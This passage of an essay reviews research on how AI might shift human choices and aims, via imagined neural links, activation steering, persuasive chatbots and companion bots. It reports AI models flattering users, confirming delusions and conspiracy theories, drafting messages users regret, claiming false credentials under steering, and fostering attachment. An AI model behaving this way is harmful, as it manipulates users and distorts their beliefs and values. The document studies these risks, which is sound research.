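Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who want to place fiduciary duties on AI that reads the brain, fear that future systems could steer a person's choice before the person is aware of making it. They also stress that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts, or decode deep mental states without much training and cooperation from the user. An algorithm that can recognise a bad mood is still far from being able to recognise a specific intention, such as a plan to resign.

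### Whether people would notice an altered choice

Psychologists have studied, without intervening in the brain, what happens when people get something they did not choose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% on a generous count. Many of the others explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, an effect called choice blindness.

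People also miss changes to their political opinions. Shortly before a Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered voters' survey answers so that the totals favoured the opposing side. The voters corrected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of the voters accepted the overall score. Almost half were then willing to consider switching between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They might not have voted that way, but the policies they were discussing were real.

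Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated and qualified the original result in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* Without help, participants missed the switched photograph about 80% of the time, but they detected it 80% of the time when an interviewer first helped them describe in detail how they had chosen. People therefore have more access to their own decisions than the first experiment suggests, though they may need help to use it. This supports having a friend review the decisions of someone with an implant.

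A conjuring trick is also an imperfect model of write access. It changes the result after the person has chosen, so the person keeps a memory of the original choice that an interviewer can recover. A device that altered a preference while it was forming might leave no earlier choice to remember. On the other hand, people care little which of two strangers' faces they picked, and they would surely be quicker to notice a change to a decision that mattered to them, such as whether to sell their house.

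### A simulation with a language model

Nobody could ethically connect an AI to a healthy person's planning to see whether the AI took over. In *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers at the MIT Media Lab used a large language model as a stand-in for the person. A second system, which they call an AI-Symbiont, read and altered the model's internal activity.

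They altered it by a technique called activation steering. A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers, known as activations. Researchers record these while the model behaves in one way and again while it behaves in the opposite way, and the average difference gives them a direction, v. They can then change the activations h to

h + αv,

where α sets the strength and sign of the push. The AI company Anthropic, in *Persona vectors*, describes using this method to make a model flatter its user or invent facts.

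*What If AI Lived Inside Your Mind?* (2026) used one of Meta's LLaMA-3.2 models as the stand-in, and the directions included one for creative answers and one for factual answers. When the model was working on a creative task, a push in the creative direction counted as augmentation, and a push in the factual direction counted as "amputation" because it worked against the task. *Deconstruct* (2026), a language model's critique of the paper, discusses another example in which harmful steering led the model to claim credentials it did not have.

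Amputation worsened performance more than augmentation improved it. The researchers suggest that the risks of badly aimed brain stimulation may therefore be considerably greater than the benefits of well-aimed stimulation.

There is a more general reason to expect this result. Suppose a system performs best at one particular setting, and its losses grow with the square of its distance from that setting. If it starts at a distance d and a push moves it by s, then

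gain from a helpful push = 2ds − s²

loss from a harmful push = 2ds + s².

With d and s both equal to 1, the helpful push gains 1 and the harmful push loses 3. Any system that is already working fairly well has more to lose than to gain. The same is probably true of a healthy brain, but we can't use the simulation to estimate how large the difference would be.

A language model is weak evidence about a brain for several other reasons. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) acknowledges major differences between evolved nervous systems and engineered networks, even though researchers can study both by intervening in them. In the simulation, the second system could read and change the model's activations exactly, whereas an electrode picks up a small, noisy sample and stimulates whatever lies nearby. The steering also left the model's learned settings unchanged, but a brain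 adapts to repeated stimulation, which might weaken the effect or make it permanent.

Language models can also be wrong about people's inner lives. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), whose work is listed on MIT Media Lab's *Cyborg Psychology* page, used language models to estimate the well-being of 64,000 people in 64 countries and found that the models misjudged it. The simulation is perhaps most useful for helping designers think of ways an implant could go wrong before anyone builds it.

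### From a mood to a chosen goal

Experiments on animals have produced more precise effects than the human studies. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical Microstimulation Influences Judgements of Motion Direction*, trained monkeys to report which way a pattern of dots was moving. When the researchers stimulated neurons that respond to movement in one direction, the monkeys reported that direction more often. The signal changed what the monkeys saw but not their goal, which was still to earn a reward by answering correctly. A merged AI could similarly influence a careful driver by making a gap in the traffic look wider.

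In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) genetically modified mice so that light could reactivate the neurons that had been active while the mice explored a box. They then reactivated these neurons while shocking the mice in a different box. Later the mice froze with fear in the first box, where they had never been shocked. Because this false memory was about a specific place, the experiment is some of the best evidence that a signal can create a specific thought. But the researchers recorded a pattern that the mouse's own brain had produced and attached fear to it, rather than composing the memory of the box themselves.

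A considered goal would be much harder to write into the brain. A manager's plan to persuade her board to sell the company draws on what she knows about the board, the company and her own future, and her brain presumably stores this knowledge differently from anyone else's. Doctors' electrodes stimulate many neurons at once. They can trigger a movement or an urge, raise or flatten a mood, and change someone's appetite for risk, but no experiment has used them to give a person a complex goal that somebody else had chosen.

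An AI might not need to write the goal directly if it could reward the person for moving towards it. In *Rat Navigation Guided by Remote Control*, Talwar, Xu and colleagues (2002) cued rats to turn left or right by stimulating the brain areas that receive signals from their whiskers. When a rat turned correctly, they stimulated its reward system. After training, they could guide rats over obstacles and through brightly lit open spaces that rats normally avoid, without needing to know how a rat's brain represents a route.

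Ines's link worked on the same principle, but unlike the rats, she could have noticed the pattern and asked for help. Nobody has tested whether small rewards like these, delivered to the brain over a year, would change what a person thinks is worth doing.

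## How far AI shifts people's aims without an implant

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI every week without an implant. In Altman's broad sense of merging, which includes close friendship with a chatbot, some of them have begun to merge. If merging is a matter of degree, this is its weakest form and a baseline for judging stronger ones. An AI that can change what people want through words alone might do so more easily if it could also stimulate their brains. If words have little effect, the fear of a neural link has to be based on the effects of stimulation itself.

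### Opinions, decisions and aims

Suppose Daniel is deciding whether to look after his elderly father at home. If he asks a chatbot about a local care home and comes away thinking it is better than he had assumed, his opinion has changed. If he asks the chatbot to choose for him and sends his father the message it writes, he has delegated the decision, though he may want exactly what he wanted before. If, after months of conversation, he no longer cares much about spending time with his father, his aim has changed, which may be value drift.

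Researchers know most about how AI shifts opinions, because they can ask people the same survey question before and after a conversation with it. Some opinions are close to aims. A view on the death penalty, for example, depends partly on facts about crime and partly on how much someone values mercy.

### Opinions formed while writing

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to report that opinion in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice the assistant's bias, according to Technology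 Networks' *Using AI Can Shift Your Opinion*.

AI has improved a great deal since then, but larger experiments have found a similar effect. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and their colleagues gave biased autocomplete suggestions to people writing about social issues, including the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports. Their paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, came out in March 2026 and covers two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, even when they did not accept the suggested text. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

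The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers attribute this to users writing the biased views themselves, since putting a view into words can change what a person thinks. This is some of the best evidence that closer involvement with an AI increases its influence, because both groups saw the AI's side of the question, but only one wrote with the AI.

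*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another way an assistant can influence its user. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Their choices were sincere, as they would be for someone picking from an AI's shortlist of plans. The study was not strictly causal, so it suggests but doesn't prove that opinions shift this way. The co-writing experiments surveyed people after the writing task and can't show whether they still held their new opinions months later.

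### Opinions changed by conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, since extended) does measure persistence. It reports four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, an AI or a human tried to persuade people of one of ten positions on UK policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

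| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. Their results improved by one point, a change that could easily have been due to chance.

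In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, conversations with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and conversations with professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. A short conversation can therefore influence what people do with real money, at least when the amount is small.

Most of the influence faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. One conversation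 seems to have a small lasting effect on people's opinions, but there is no sign here that it changes their fundamental aims.

### Decisions handed to an AI

People also defer to AI when it isn't being used to persuade them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They switched their answer about 33% of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

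Deferring to an AI can be sensible, because research on human-AI teams found that adding a person to a more accurate AI often makes the results worse. Deferring is more worrying when the decision depends on what the person values. The largest body of evidence on such decisions comes from ordinary use of AI.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. AI classifiers looked for conversations that could distort a user in any of three ways:

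- **Beliefs:** the conversation could give the user a false picture of reality, for example if Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgements:** the user left moral questions to Claude, such as whether they were a good person.
- **Actions:** the user handed over decisions or actions that depend on values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written.

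The researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript. They also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The second column of figures covers conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
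|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

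Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users had delegated decisions that went wrong, and their regret suggests that their own aims had not changed. Other users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then ended relationships or confronted people because of them. Most of these users expressed no regret.

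In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs of distorted judgements or actions, and those signs often included regret. A company that trained its AI on such ratings could therefore accidentally reward disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts to test a model that scores answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

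### What conversation logs can't show

Chat logs have no comparison group. If a man leaves his wife after Claude calls her manipulative, the transcript can't show whether he would have left anyway. He may have already decided to leave and wanted someone to agree. Sharma and colleagues found that users often sought this kind of validation, so some of the influence went from the person to the AI and back.

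The study also examined each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who acted on bad advice and never came back to mention it. The researchers think they probably undercounted the harm for this reason. Examining conversations separately could also hardly detect a changed aim, since Daniel might lose interest in his father over 50 conversations that each looked harmless. Finding no distorted value judgements is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

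The proportion of rated conversations that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This might reflect changes in Claude, in who used it, in what they felt comfortable revealing or in who left ratings.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether AI changes people's aims. The researchers used activation steering, the technique from the MIT simulation, to make five versions of one of Meta's Llama models. A multiplier, λ, set how strongly each version's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. At λ = −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it was intensely warm and claimed to have feelings and experiences.

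The researchers randomly assigned these versions to 2,028 UK adults, who talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

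People came to want the AI more while enjoying it less. Those who used relationship-seeking versions also ended the month with a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, by 5.8 points after adjusting for their initial answers. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised that intention by 7.5 points. A single conversation had no clear effect on it a month later.

An intention to seek companionship is a want, so this is evidence that people's aims changed, though only slightly. They wanted more of the same kind of product, which is little evidence that AI can change someone's politics, career or loyalties. The study measured the intention at the end of the four weeks and did not establish how long it lasted or whether people acted on it. They might also have endorsed the change beforehand if they had expected good company, in which case it would not be value drift.

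After the month, participants had little reason to endorse any shift in their aims. Relationship-seeking AI made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. About 23% of participants grew more attached to the AI while enjoying it less. If 11 people discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version, the researchers would expect one more case of this pattern than if the same people discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

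These chatbots had no write access, but like Ines's link, they offered a small, immediate reward, and people came to want more of it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls the general problem "performative target shift", in which an AI's actions change the preferences people later use to judge it. A chatbot that makes people want its company and then provides it would pass the test of present values.

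AI might also change people's aims by affecting what they can imagine wanting. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that models trained on existing text may favour explanations that justify the way things are. People who rely on these models might then find it harder to picture themselves changing society. This argument is conceptual, and testing it would require a study lasting years.

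### Whether a closer link would have more influence

No study has measured whether more bandwidth between a brain and an AI would increase the AI's influence. The nearest test reduced the bandwidth of text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI normally wrote 294 words per message and began almost instantly. When they limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it averaged 55 words after a 92-second delay. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, nearly a third, and it lost its lead over the coached debaters.

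The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well when plotted on a logarithmic scale. If the difference between the two AI conditions came entirely from claims, and the same pattern continued, then multiplying the number of claims by k would add

4.2 × log k / log(37/12)

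points. Twice as many claims would add about 2.6 points, and ten times as many about 8.6. Nobody has tested the formula that far, and a reader could hardly take in 370 claims in a quarter of an hour. Nobody knows whether a neural link would remove that limit.

Still, the result complicates niplav's view that merging is little more than faster interaction. Faster interaction may make an AI more persuasive while doing little to align it. Musk mainly wants to speed up what people send to the AI, but a two-way link could also speed up what the AI sends to them.

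Other results suggest that a closer relationship with an AI doesn't always give it more influence. In Kirk and colleagues' study, attachment and the desire for future companionship peaked with moderately relationship-seeking versions, at about λ = 0.5, and the most intense version put people off. Giving the AI a memory of past conversations made little difference to most outcomes. These results are only partly reassuring, because a company or an AI seeking influence could choose the most effective level of relationship-seeking. The typical model released in 2025 was already at about λ = 0.28, and newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking.

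### The defences people still have

Someone using a chatbot can close the window, check another source or ask a friend. These defences may help explain why the AI's effect on opinions shrank so much over several months, although forgetting would produce the same decline. They also give people a chance to notice a mistake, as the users who regretted their messages did.

Defences that have to work during the conversation seem weaker. Warning people that the writing assistant was biased, before or after they used it, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people were about as likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when few of its claims were false as when many were.

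AI can also weaken the habit of asking friends for advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied sycophantic AI, which readily affirms what its users already think, in five experiments with 3,075 people. After three weeks, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. If Daniel stops asking his sister for advice, he may lose the chance to hear from her that he is making excuses.

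A neural link could weaken these defences further. Gutoreva and colleagues stress source monitoring, which means remembering where a claim came from and deciding how far to trust it. An implant's suggestions might not be labelled with their source, as a chatbot's words are when they appear on a screen under a company's name.

A link that someone wore all day would also leave no time for its influence to fade. A monthly week off, like the one that might have helped Ines, would allow some time for that. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured the fading after five to ten months, so we can't tell from their results whether a week would be long enough.
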